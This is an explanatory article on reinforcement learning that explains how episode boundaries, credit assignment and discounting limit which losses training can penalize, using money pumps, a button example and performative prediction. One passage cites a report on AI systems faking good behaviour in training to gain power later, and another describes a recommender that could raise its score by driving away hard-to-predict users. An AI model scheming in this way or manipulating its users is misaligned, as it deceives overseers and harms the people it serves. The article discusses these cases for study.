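# Episode boundaries and credit assignment as limits on what reinforcement learning can penalize

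## Episodes, returns and exploitable preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, numbers that score the results of its actions. A training rule adjusts the program so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing systems and robots, and since 2022 developers have used it at scale on large language models (LLMs).

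Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, such as one game, one trip through a maze, or one answer to a question. The training rule adds up the rewards within each episode and starts again from zero in the next. This suits chess, where one game doesn't affect the next. It is less clearly suitable when a loss comes from the combined effect of choices in different episodes. A standard example from decision theory, the study of rational choice, is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can pay a little for each of several trades and end up holding exactly what it started with. Whether training can penalize that agent depends on where episodes begin and end, and on how the training rule connects rewards with the actions that caused them.

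### A task in three steps

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives each available action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state $s$.

Suppose an agent has to get through a locked door. It starts at a shop, where it can buy a key (reward −1) or buy nothing (reward 0). It then reaches a fork, where the left and right paths both lead to the door and both give a reward of 0. At the door the agent pushes, and gets a reward of 5 if it has the key and 0 if it does not. The attempt then ends, and the agent returns to the shop without a key. "At the fork with a key" and "at the fork without a key" are different states because having the key changes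 the reward at the door.

One such attempt is an episode: a stretch of interaction, from a starting state to an ending, over which the rule adds up reward. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Let $R_{t+1}$ be the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and let $T$ be the step at which the episode ends. Then the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T .$$

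The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, and an agent that buys the key gets a return of $-1 + 0 + 5 = 4$ from the shop, compared with 0 for an agent that passes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from buying is $-1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 3.05$. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, so buying returns −1 and passing has the higher return.

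The goal of training is to maximize expected return, which is the average return over the episodes a policy would produce. A policy that buys the key with probability $p$ has an expected return of $4p$ in the undiscounted task, so the best policy always buys it.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the same vocabulary to language models in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode is one full response. Usually a single reward comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and nearly all training frameworks set $\gamma = 1$.

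### Two ways to update

Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. The classic one is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and $\alpha$ for a small step size, the update after an episode is, for each step $t$,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

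The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action $A_t$ more probable in state $S_t$, and the return $G_t$ sets how far to move. A negative return moves the parameters the other way. (With $\gamma$ below 1 the exact rule has a further factor $\gamma^t$, which is 1 in the undiscounted case.)

In the key task, suppose one parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of buying at the shop, with $\pi(\text{buy}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the agent buys half the time, and the gradient term for buying is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If it buys, opens the door and gets its return of 4, then with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\theta$ rises by $0.1 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and the probability of buying goes from 0.50 to about 0.55. If it passes, the return is 0 and $\theta$ doesn't change.

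Most versions subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, from $G_t$, so that an action becomes more likely only when it does better than usual. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average reward.

Value-based methods take another route. They estimate the return of each action in each state and prefer the action with the highest estimate. The best-known example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins developed in his 1989 doctoral thesis and which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, set out in journal form. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the method applies

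$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The new estimate blends the old one with a fresh one, $y$, which is the reward just observed plus the highest estimate for any action in the next state. Using an estimated value of the next state in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. When the episode ends, there is no next state, so the rule uses 0 for that value.

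REINFORCE has to wait for the end of the episode, while Q-learning can update in the middle of one. What it gives up in exchange is visible if the agent buys the key and takes the left path in four episodes running. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$:

| After episode | Buy at the shop | Left path, with key | Push the door, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
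| 2 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 2.50 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 3.44 | 4.69 |

With more episodes, the estimates approach the true values of 4, 5 and 5. But for three episodes, the estimate for the purchase, the only decision that matters in the task, is lower than the estimate of 0 for passing.

### Why late rewards are hard

The table shows a small case of the credit assignment problem, which is how to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward or loss. The reward for buying the key comes two steps after the purchase. Q-learning passes that reward back one step per episode, and until it reaches the purchase, the agent's estimate for buying reflects only the price of the key. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would buy once, record −0.5 and never buy again. Designers therefore make such agents act at random some of the time.

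REINFORCE has the opposite problem. It credits the purchase with the reward of 5 within a single episode, but it gives the choice of path the same credit, because the return from the fork is also 5. The update therefore makes "left" more likely, although "right" would have done as well. Over many episodes, the updates reinforce both paths equally and the error averages out. In the short run, the error adds noise, which gets worse as episodes grow longer and more actions share credit for one outcome.

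Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961 as dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They define it as learning the influence of an action over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit matters because an agent with unlimited episodes could try every action in every state until luck averaged out. With limited episodes, it has to tell good decisions from lucky ones, and delay makes this harder because the effect of an early action looks faint by the time the reward comes. The survey also lists two other obstacles, both of which appear in the example of the left and right paths: actions that have no influence, and cases where many routes lead to the same result.

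Bootstrapping makes estimates vary less from episode to episode but introduces bias, as Pignatelli and colleagues explain, because the estimates depend on other estimates that may be wrong. Whether bootstrapping or complete returns work better depends on the task. For language models, most developers have used complete returns. Yang and colleagues find that the usual methods give every token in a response the same signal, whatever that token contributed, and that this works well for short answers with checkable results but becomes limiting as responses grow longer. One remedy, VinePPO, uses the fact that a model can restart from any point in a text. It samples several completions of a partial response and uses their average result as the value of the point where that response stops, which separates the good steps from the bad ones but requires more sampling.

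"Late", in all these examples, means late within the same episode.

### Preferences that run in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a dean offering a candidate academic contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500 and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank means only slightly less pay, but prefers C to A, because the larger pay gap outweighs the difference in rank. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean a 20-dollar bribe to swap it for C, another 20 to swap C for B, and another 20 to swap B for A, preferring the new contract each time. The candidate now has the original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean offers C again.

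Preferences like these are cyclic. Writing $\succ$ for "is preferred to", they run $A \succ B \succ C \succ A$. No ranking of the three contracts can produce them, because a scoring function $u$ that represented these preferences would have to satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which would make $u(A)$ greater than itself.

Preference cycles can arise without carelessness. In Gustafsson's example, someone with a sweet tooth compares coffees with one, two or three lumps of sugar. They can't taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste alike they prefer the one with less sugar, so they prefer one lump to two and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three. Majority voting can also produce a cycle. If a third of a group ranks the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer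 B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published an example involving contracts in 1955, and the name dates from 1965. The pump works only if, whenever the agent prefers A to B, there is some fee, perhaps a tiny one, at which it still prefers A minus the fee to B. Otherwise the agent could escape by refusing to pay for any trade.

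Philosophers use the pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, but the version with the dean is too weak for that purpose. Gustafsson holds that in a convincing argument the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. An agent who knows the series can reason backwards. At the third offer, holding B, it would pay a fee to get A back. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A minus the fee, which is worse than C. So the agent takes C at the first offer, refuses the second, and never pays for something it could have kept for free.

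He answers this in *Money-Pump Arguments* by rearranging the offers. The losing offer now comes first. The agent starts with A and can pay a fee to keep it, with no further trades. If it declines, it is offered B, and if it declines that too, it is offered C. Declining all three would let it keep A for free. Reasoning backwards, though, the agent would accept C at the last offer, since it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus the fee and B, and it prefers A minus the fee, so it pays. This pump works because of the same foresight that blocked the simple one.

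One objection is that the agent acts sensibly when it pays, because it cannot force its later self to decline every offer. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given the preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cycle is why the agent cannot rely on its later self to keep A. That reply seems right, though how much it proves about rationality is disputed. Gustafsson's book argues at length against the alternative view that a rational agent can adopt a plan and stick to it.

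For training, whether the agent's preferences are irrational matters less than the fees it pays to the money pump. Gustafsson keeps those preferences fixed throughout each example, as he must to test them, but training is meant to change them. The relevant question is whether the fees ever enter a quantity used to update the agent's parameters.

### A pump inside one episode

Suppose the agent again trades the contracts for a fee of 1 per swap, and the whole sequence of trades is one episode. "Preference" now refers only to the policy's behavior, so the agent prefers C to A if, when it holds A, it will usually pay 1 to swap A for C. The agent begins with contract A. If it refuses an offer, the episode ends and it keeps the contract it holds. The only rewards are the fees, and $\gamma = 1$.

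| Step | Swap | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A for C | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | C for B | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | B for A | −1 | −1 |

After going once round the circle, the agent holds the contract it began with and has a return of −3 for the episode. Refusing the first offer would have left it with the same contract and a return of 0.

Suppose each swap has its own parameter, of the same kind as the one for the key, and the agent starts out accepting each offer with probability 0.9. After this single episode, REINFORCE with a step size of 1 lowers the three probabilities to about 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89. The first swap's probability falls the most because all three fees come after it. Each further trip round the circle lowers the probabilities again, so the agent gradually becomes more likely to refuse the first offer.

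Q-learning leads to the same behaviour as REINFORCE, but with different numbers. Its estimate for accepting the first offer settles at −1, compared with a REINFORCE return of −3, because the maximum in the formula uses the value of the best next action, which is to refuse the next offer. Refusing the first offer is worth 0, so a Q-learning agent refuses it.

If the contracts themselves have value, the designer can also give the agent a final reward of $w_A$, $w_B$ or $w_C$, depending on which contract it holds. Some single swaps may then increase the return. But whatever values the designer picks, the full circle of swaps yields $w_A - 3$, which is 3 less than the $w_A$ the agent would get by refusing the first offer.

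Training has discouraged the sequence of three swaps, which costs 3, but it can do this by removing one preference in the cycle and leaving the other two intact. Once the agent refuses the first offer almost every time, it almost never holds C or B, so updates seldom reach the choices it would make there. It may still be disposed to pay for B when it holds C, and for A when it holds B.

The return is −3 because all three fees fall in one episode and are added together. The agent's preferences don't require this. The agent could be offered C for A in one episode, B for C in a later one, and A for B in a third, with other episodes in between.

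## Why a loss in a later episode is missing from the update

An agent can only make the three swaps in separate episodes if it begins an episode holding the contract it held at the end of an earlier one. A choice in one episode then changes the conditions in which another one starts. The usual training rules leave this effect out, and a smaller example than the money pump makes it easier to find exactly where it drops out of the formulas.

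### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay about agents that value only immediate reward, describes an environment where an agent can press a button or not in each episode. Pressing it gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next.

Suppose the agent presses with probability $p$ in every episode and cannot tell whether it pressed in the previous one. On average, each episode gains $p$ from its own press and loses $10p$ from any press in the previous episode, so the long-run reward per episode is $p - 10p = -9p$. The best policy never presses and gets 0, while a policy that always presses gets −9 per episode.

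Episodic training calculates the return of each episode separately. The expected return is $p - 10$ for an episode that follows a press and $p$ for one that follows a refusal. Both have a slope of +1 in $p$, although the slope of the long-run reward is −9. A policy-gradient method follows the slope of +1, so it increases $p$. With one parameter $\theta$ of the kind used in the key task, a starting probability of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, following the average update brings $p$ to 0.9 after about 130 episodes and to 0.99 after about 1,100. The average reward per episode falls from −4.5 to −8.9 along the way.

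One reader commented under the essay that it seemed "very weird" for an action to affect the reward of a later episode. A reply explained that the example is meant to break the assumption that episodes are independent, which is part of the standard definition. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) defines the episodic setting as one in which interaction breaks into independent episodes, each with a starting state drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the policy's parameters. The button violates this because the policy affects how often an episode starts with a penalty of 10 already due.

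### Better behaviour and better starts

To see what the violation costs, let the distribution of starting states depend on the parameters. Write $V_\theta(s)$ for the average return of an episode that starts in state $s$ when the policy has parameters $\theta$. Write $d_\theta(s)$ for the share of episodes that start in $s$ when the agent keeps those parameters for a long time, and assume that these shares settle down. In the button example there are two starting states, "after a press" and "after a refusal". The long-run reward per episode is the average over starts of the return from each start:

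$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\, V_\theta(s).$$

The parameters now appear in two places, so the product rule gives a derivative with two terms:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_s d_\theta(s)\, \nabla V_\theta(s)}_{\text{better behaviour from each start}} + \underbrace{\sum_s V_\theta(s)\, \nabla d_\theta(s)}_{\text{better starts}}.$$

The behaviour term measures how much the return would improve if the mix of starts stayed as it is. The starts term measures how much the average would improve if the agent behaved the same within each episode but began more of them in good states. For the button, with the derivative taken in $p$, the pieces are:

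| Start | Share of episodes | Expected return | Slope of the return | Slope of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a press | $p$ | $p - 10$ | 1 | 1 |
| After a refusal | $1-p$ | $p$ | 1 | −1 |

The behaviour term is $p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1$. The starts term is $(p - 10) \cdot 1 + p \cdot (-1) = -10$. They sum to −9, the slope of $-9p$.

### The term that REINFORCE computes

REINFORCE relies on the identity $\nabla P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x)\, \nabla \ln P_\theta(x)$, where $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability of an outcome $x$. The gradient of the average return is therefore itself an average, in which each episode contributes its return multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability, so a program can estimate the gradient by running episodes.

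With starting states that depend on the policy, the probability of a whole episode has three kinds of factor: the probability of its start, the probabilities the policy gave to the actions, and the probabilities with which the environment moved from state to state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's own factors disappear from the gradient because they don't contain $\theta$. That leaves

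$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ G_0 \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t) \Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[ G_0\, \nabla \ln d_\theta(S_0) \big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over episodes. The first average is the REINFORCE update without discounting. (The earlier formula used $G_t$ in place of $G_0$, which changes nothing on average, because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it.) For a given start it equals $\nabla V_\theta(s)$, so over all starts it gives the behaviour term. Written out, the second average is $\sum_s d_\theta(s)\, V_\theta(s)\, \nabla d_\theta(s) / d_\theta(s)$, which is the starts term. REINFORCE contains nothing that corresponds to it.

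The update leaves out $\nabla \ln d_\theta$ for a practical reason as well as by convention. The designer builds the policy, so a program can compute the gradient of $\ln \pi_\theta$ exactly. But the starting distribution $d_\theta$ depends on the environment and a long series of earlier episodes, and usually nobody has a formula for it. If the starting distribution is fixed, as in the definition that Nota and Thomas use, $\nabla \ln d_\theta$ is zero and leaving it out changes nothing.

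### Luck in the starting state

One objection is that training might pick up the missing effect indirectly. An agent that mostly refrains has mostly good episodes, which produce large positive updates, so the behaviour that leads to good starts might get stronger anyway. Joe Carlsmith raises this doubt in a footnote to *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. In his example, each day is an episode, and the agent can either defect by taking a reward of 1 for itself or cooperate by giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent.

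Several researchers told Carlsmith that at least some reinforcement learning algorithms would train the agent to defect, because they strengthen high-reward actions within the episode rather than the policies that led to a good episode. He accepts this as a likely default but remains "a bit confused". Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the previous day's agent cooperated. It then expects a reward of 5 from cooperating and 6 from defecting. In a good episode it gets 10 or 11, far more than it expected. Carlsmith suggests that if the update is proportional to this surprise, policies that reach good episodes might be reinforced, at least initially.

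The effect he describes averages out to exactly zero. Let $L$ be 1 if the previous agent cooperated and 0 if it defected, and let $C$ be 1 if the current agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The reward is $10L + (1 - C)$, a part that depends on luck and a part that depends on the current action. With a baseline $b$ for the expected reward, the update is proportional to

$$\big(10L - b\big)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(A) + (1 - C)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(A),$$

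where $A$ is the action. Two facts dispose of the part that contains the luck. The first concerns the gradient term alone. Averaged over the actions the policy might draw, it is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The second fact is that the policy draws $A$ using only its current parameters, so once those are given, $A$ is independent of $L$. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The luck part of the expected update is therefore the average of $10L - b$ multiplied by zero. What remains is the gradient of the average of $1 - C$, and that always favours defection.

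Carlsmith's own numbers make a good check. With a probability of 0.5 for each action and a baseline of 5.5, the four possible episodes are equally likely:

| Previous agent | Current action | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Gradient term | Update to $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 11 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −2.75 |
| Defected | Cooperate | 0 | −5.5 | 0.5 | −2.75 |
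| Defected | Defect | 1 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 |

Here a higher $\theta$ means more cooperation. The average update is −0.25, and it would be the same without the gift of 10. Carlsmith is right that a good episode strengthens cooperation when the agent cooperates in it. But it strengthens defection slightly more when the agent defects in it, and the agent defects as often in good episodes as in bad ones.

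The argument also holds when the odds are uneven. If an agent already cooperates 90% of the time, the gradient term is 0.1 for cooperating and −0.9 for defecting. Cooperation is nine times as frequent, so the terms average to zero.

His "at least initially" holds for individual runs. Without the gift, all four updates in the table would be exactly −0.25. With it they range from −2.75 to 2.25, so the noise is about ten times as large as the trend, and a run of lucky cooperative days can raise the probability of cooperation for a while. Unlucky streaks lower it, and only the trend of −0.25 accumulates.

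The same holds as training changes the parameters. The previous day's action affected the current starting state and, through an update, the current parameters, but given those parameters, the current action is still newly sampled from the policy.

The same proof applies separately to each starting state when the agent can see where it starts. For each start, the gradient terms again average to zero, so the general level of reward from that start has no effect on the update. The agent can learn to behave differently after a good start and a bad one, but it gets no credit for reaching the good one. In GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, the cancellation is exact even in a small sample, because an easy prompt raises the scores of the whole group and their average equally.

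The proof fails if the action carries information about the start that the policy's formula leaves out. This would happen if the same random numbers generated the actions of successive days, or if a designer ran many copies with different parameters and kept the ones with the best results. Cooperators would then tend to have cooperative predecessors, and the effects of luck would no longer cancel out. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation in a case where copies were selected this way.

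*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a related worry. An agent that believes its predecessors are very like itself could conclude that if it refrains from pressing, they probably refrained too, and so it should refrain even though it values only its own episode. Carlsmith compares policy-gradient updates to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, and the proof supports this comparison for expected updates. Successive agents resemble each other because they share parameters, and given those parameters, the action drawn on one day is no evidence about the action drawn the day before. Refraining lowers the reward in its own episode by 1, and the expected update penalizes it for that, whatever reasoning led the agent to refrain.

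### The value after an ending

Q-learning reaches the same limit by a shorter route. In its target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, later rewards can reach an earlier action only through the second part, which is 0 at the end of an episode. Nota and Thomas get this zero by formalizing an ending as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 forever. The target for the last action of an episode is then just

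$$y = r.$$

Code usually implements this with a flag that marks the final step and sets the estimated next value to zero. The update never uses the next episode's starting state as $s'$, even if the last action strongly affected it.

In the button example every episode has one action, so every target is a bare reward. If the agent can see whether it pressed last time, its estimates settle at these values:

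| Start | Press | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| After a press | −9 | −10 |
| After a refusal | 1 | 0 |

The loss of 10 appears in both columns of the table's first row, so it doesn't affect the comparison between pressing and refraining. Pressing is better by 1 in each row, so the agent always presses.

If the designer removed the flag and let the estimates run across the boundary, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the result would reverse, even though the rewards and the environment stayed the same. The best plan after a refusal would be to keep refusing, which is worth 0. Pressing would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$, because it leads to a start that is worse by 10.

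An agent that can't see the previous action has a single value estimate for pressing, averaged over both kinds of start. The proof about luck doesn't apply to this average, because Q-learning has no gradient terms that sum to zero. If presses tend to follow presses, the estimate for pressing includes more of the penalties. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning sometimes settles on the far-sighted action for this reason.

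### No path, no credit, no record

A loss outside the episode can be missing from the update for three different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes the environment resets after each episode, as in chess or the key task, so nothing the agent did can affect the next one. The shares $d_\theta$ then don't depend on $\theta$, the starts term is zero, and the episodic update is the complete gradient of what happens in training. If the dean hands the agent contract A at the start of every episode, no swap affects any other episode. The loss can still occur after training if the agent keeps its contracts from one occasion to the next. A better estimate of the gradient would not include this loss, because it does not occur in the training data. To penalize the loss, the designer would have to change the training environment so that contracts carry over between episodes.

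The button is the other kind of case, in which a causal path exists and the reward arrives but no update credits it to the action responsible. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a minimal test of this. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, and the state at each step is simply its previous action, which it cannot observe. The rewards are:

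| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in both rows, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE at $\gamma = 0$, which makes each step its own episode. If the agent cooperates with probability $q$, its long-run reward is $0.5q - 0.5$. The slope of 0.5 is the sum of a behaviour term of −0.5 and a starts term of +1, and the update contains only the behaviour term. In the experiments the agents learned to defect, as the formula predicts. Adding an outer loop of selection around training, with the rewards unchanged, led many of them to cooperate.

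They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not acquire the behaviour at better than chance rates even with unlimited capacity and training. Hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. Similarly, when the later loss from pressing the button is hidden, an agent might still refrain from pressing it, but for some reason other than that loss.

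The remaining reason is that the loss is not recorded in any reward. Suppose the dean's bribes come out of a bank account whose balance has no influence on any reward. Both terms of the derivative are built from recorded rewards, so the lost money appears in neither the behaviour term nor the starts term. Neither a longer episode nor a perfect estimate of $\nabla d_\theta$ would help unless someone measures the balance and includes it in the reward.

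One of Krueger and colleagues' examples shows why it matters whether training gives no credit for an effect or the score does not measure it. A news recommender is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise that score by predicting better, or by changing who its users are, for instance by driving away the types that are hard to predict. A myopic recommender gets no credit for the second method, so that incentive stays hidden. The starts term would give it credit, because it counts the policy's effect on how later episodes start. If the designer added that term without also measuring the harm to users, training would begin to favour driving them away. In a case like this, the designer may prefer to leave the term out.

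### Predictions that change their own data

The same omission occurs in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers and there are no episodes. Krueger and colleagues also tested a model that predicts two random numbers, both centred on 0, so the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training by gradient descent still settles on 0 and 0, even though predicting more than 0.5 would reduce the loss at the next step.

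*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this kind of problem. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when the bank uses a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(Z; \theta)$ be the loss, or penalty for error, on a data point $Z$. The best model can then be defined in two ways.

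A performative optimum is a model that minimizes the loss on the data it brings about, $\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$, with both occurrences of $\theta$ free to vary. A performatively stable point is a model that has the lowest loss on its own data when those data are held fixed. Retraining on fresh data from a stable model gives the same model back. Stability corresponds to a behaviour term of zero, while optimality in general requires the whole derivative to be zero.

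"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the coin comes up heads with probability $\frac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence. The model predicts $\frac12 + \theta X$, and its loss is the squared error. The stable point is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimum is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

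With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable point at 0.25. The optimum is at 0.33. The more extreme prediction there is slightly wrong about the coin it creates, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, and the average loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Retraining doesn't reach the optimum because each round treats the coin as fixed.

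The gap is small in the coin example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it often is. If the loss has a minimum curvature $c$, the distance between any stable point and any optimum is at most $2L\varepsilon/c$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit and $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. The gap is therefore small when the parameters only weakly influence the data.

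The bound gives no guarantee for the button example, because the expected reward for a fixed mix of starting states is linear in $p$ and so has zero curvature. Always pressing is stable, since a press adds 1 to the reward from any starting state, but it is the worst available policy. The optimal policy is never to press.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets the rewards and the environment's transitions depend on the policy in use, and proves that repeated optimization converges, under suitable conditions, to a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) reports that earlier methods all aimed at stable policies, which can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount that further training does not remove.

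The missing term can be estimated. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient into the same two parts and gives an example in which following only the behaviour part leads to a $\theta$ exactly twice the optimal one. The paper's method estimates the other part, but it needs a record of how the data shifted as the parameters changed over previous rounds.

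Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive a version for reinforcement learning that adds two terms to the usual policy gradient, one for how the policy changes the rewards and one for how it changes the transitions. They keep the distribution of starting states fixed, so the button would need a further term of the same type, the average of $G_0\, \nabla \ln d_\theta(S_0)$ from the derivation above.

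The extra work is modest for the button. The designer runs the agent for many episodes at $p = 0.5$ and many more at $p = 0.6$, finds average rewards of about −4.5 and −5.4, and divides the difference by 0.1 to get −9. The work grows quickly with the number of parameters. The method of Izzo and colleagues needs at least as many previous rounds as the model has parameters, so in that form it can't be used for a language model with billions of parameters. Chen and Huang avoid this requirement by comparing pairs of slightly different policies, but each policy must run long enough for the environment to respond to it.

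## Discounting and cut-off episodes

Losses that occur after an episode ends are left out of the update. A discount factor below 1 also shrinks losses within the episode, and shrinks them more the longer they are delayed. If the delay is long enough, the discounted loss is smaller than the gain from the same behaviour, and training encourages that behaviour even when the undiscounted loss is larger than the gain.

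### How quickly a loss fades

A reward that arrives $k$ steps after another has $\gamma^k$ times its weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty has 0.37 of its full weight if it arrives after 100 steps and about 0.00004 if it arrives after 1,000. The weight halves roughly every 69 steps.

Suppose the button gives a reward of 1 immediately and a penalty of 10 $k$ steps later in the same episode. Pressing it then changes the discounted return by $1 - 10\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is close to zero at 229 steps, since $\ln 10 / (-\ln 0.99) \approx 229$. Training discourages pressing if the penalty comes sooner than that and encourages it if the penalty comes later, although the undiscounted total is −9 either way.

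The discount weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon. An endless stream of rewards of 1 has the same discounted value as that many undiscounted rewards of 1.

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Weight after 100 steps | Delay at which a loss of 10 equals a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.006 | 45 |
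| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 2,301 |
| 1 | none | 1 | never |

A large enough loss can still matter well beyond the effective horizon, but the delay over which it matters grows slowly with its size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 10 outweighs an immediate gain of 1 up to a delay of about 229 steps. Making the loss a hundred times larger only triples that delay, to about 687 steps.

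A money pump can exploit this even when all the losses fall within one episode. Suppose the dean pays the agent 0.2 for signing each new contract and collects the fee of 1 later. One trip round the circle costs the agent $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fee due more than 160 steps after the signing is discounted to less than 0.2, so every swap raises the return. Training then makes the agent more willing to go round the circle.

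### Shrinkage and noise

Distant effects are also hard to learn when $\gamma = 1$, because the rewards in between add noise to the return. Suppose the penalty comes 1,000 steps after the press, and each step in between adds an independent random reward with a standard deviation of 1. The return then has a standard deviation of about 32, more than three times the size of the −9 difference between pressing and refraining. It takes about 100 episodes with a press and 100 without for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the delay were 100,000 steps, it would take about 10,000 of each.

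That takes a lot of sampling, but the estimate is unbiased, so more episodes bring it closer to −9. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the standard deviation falls to about 7, because the random rewards are discounted too. But more episodes now bring the estimate closer to +1 instead of −9, since the penalty counts for only 0.0004.

Discounting therefore reduces noise but adds bias. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) describes this as the traditional explanation for discounting, and also cites an argument that discounting reduces errors in learned value estimates. In both cases, the designer usually cares about the undiscounted total and uses $\gamma$ to help with learning. Nota and Thomas remark that the discounted return corresponds to few real tasks.

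### A weight that most programs leave out

If the discounted return from the start of the episode really is the goal, its gradient is

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big].$$

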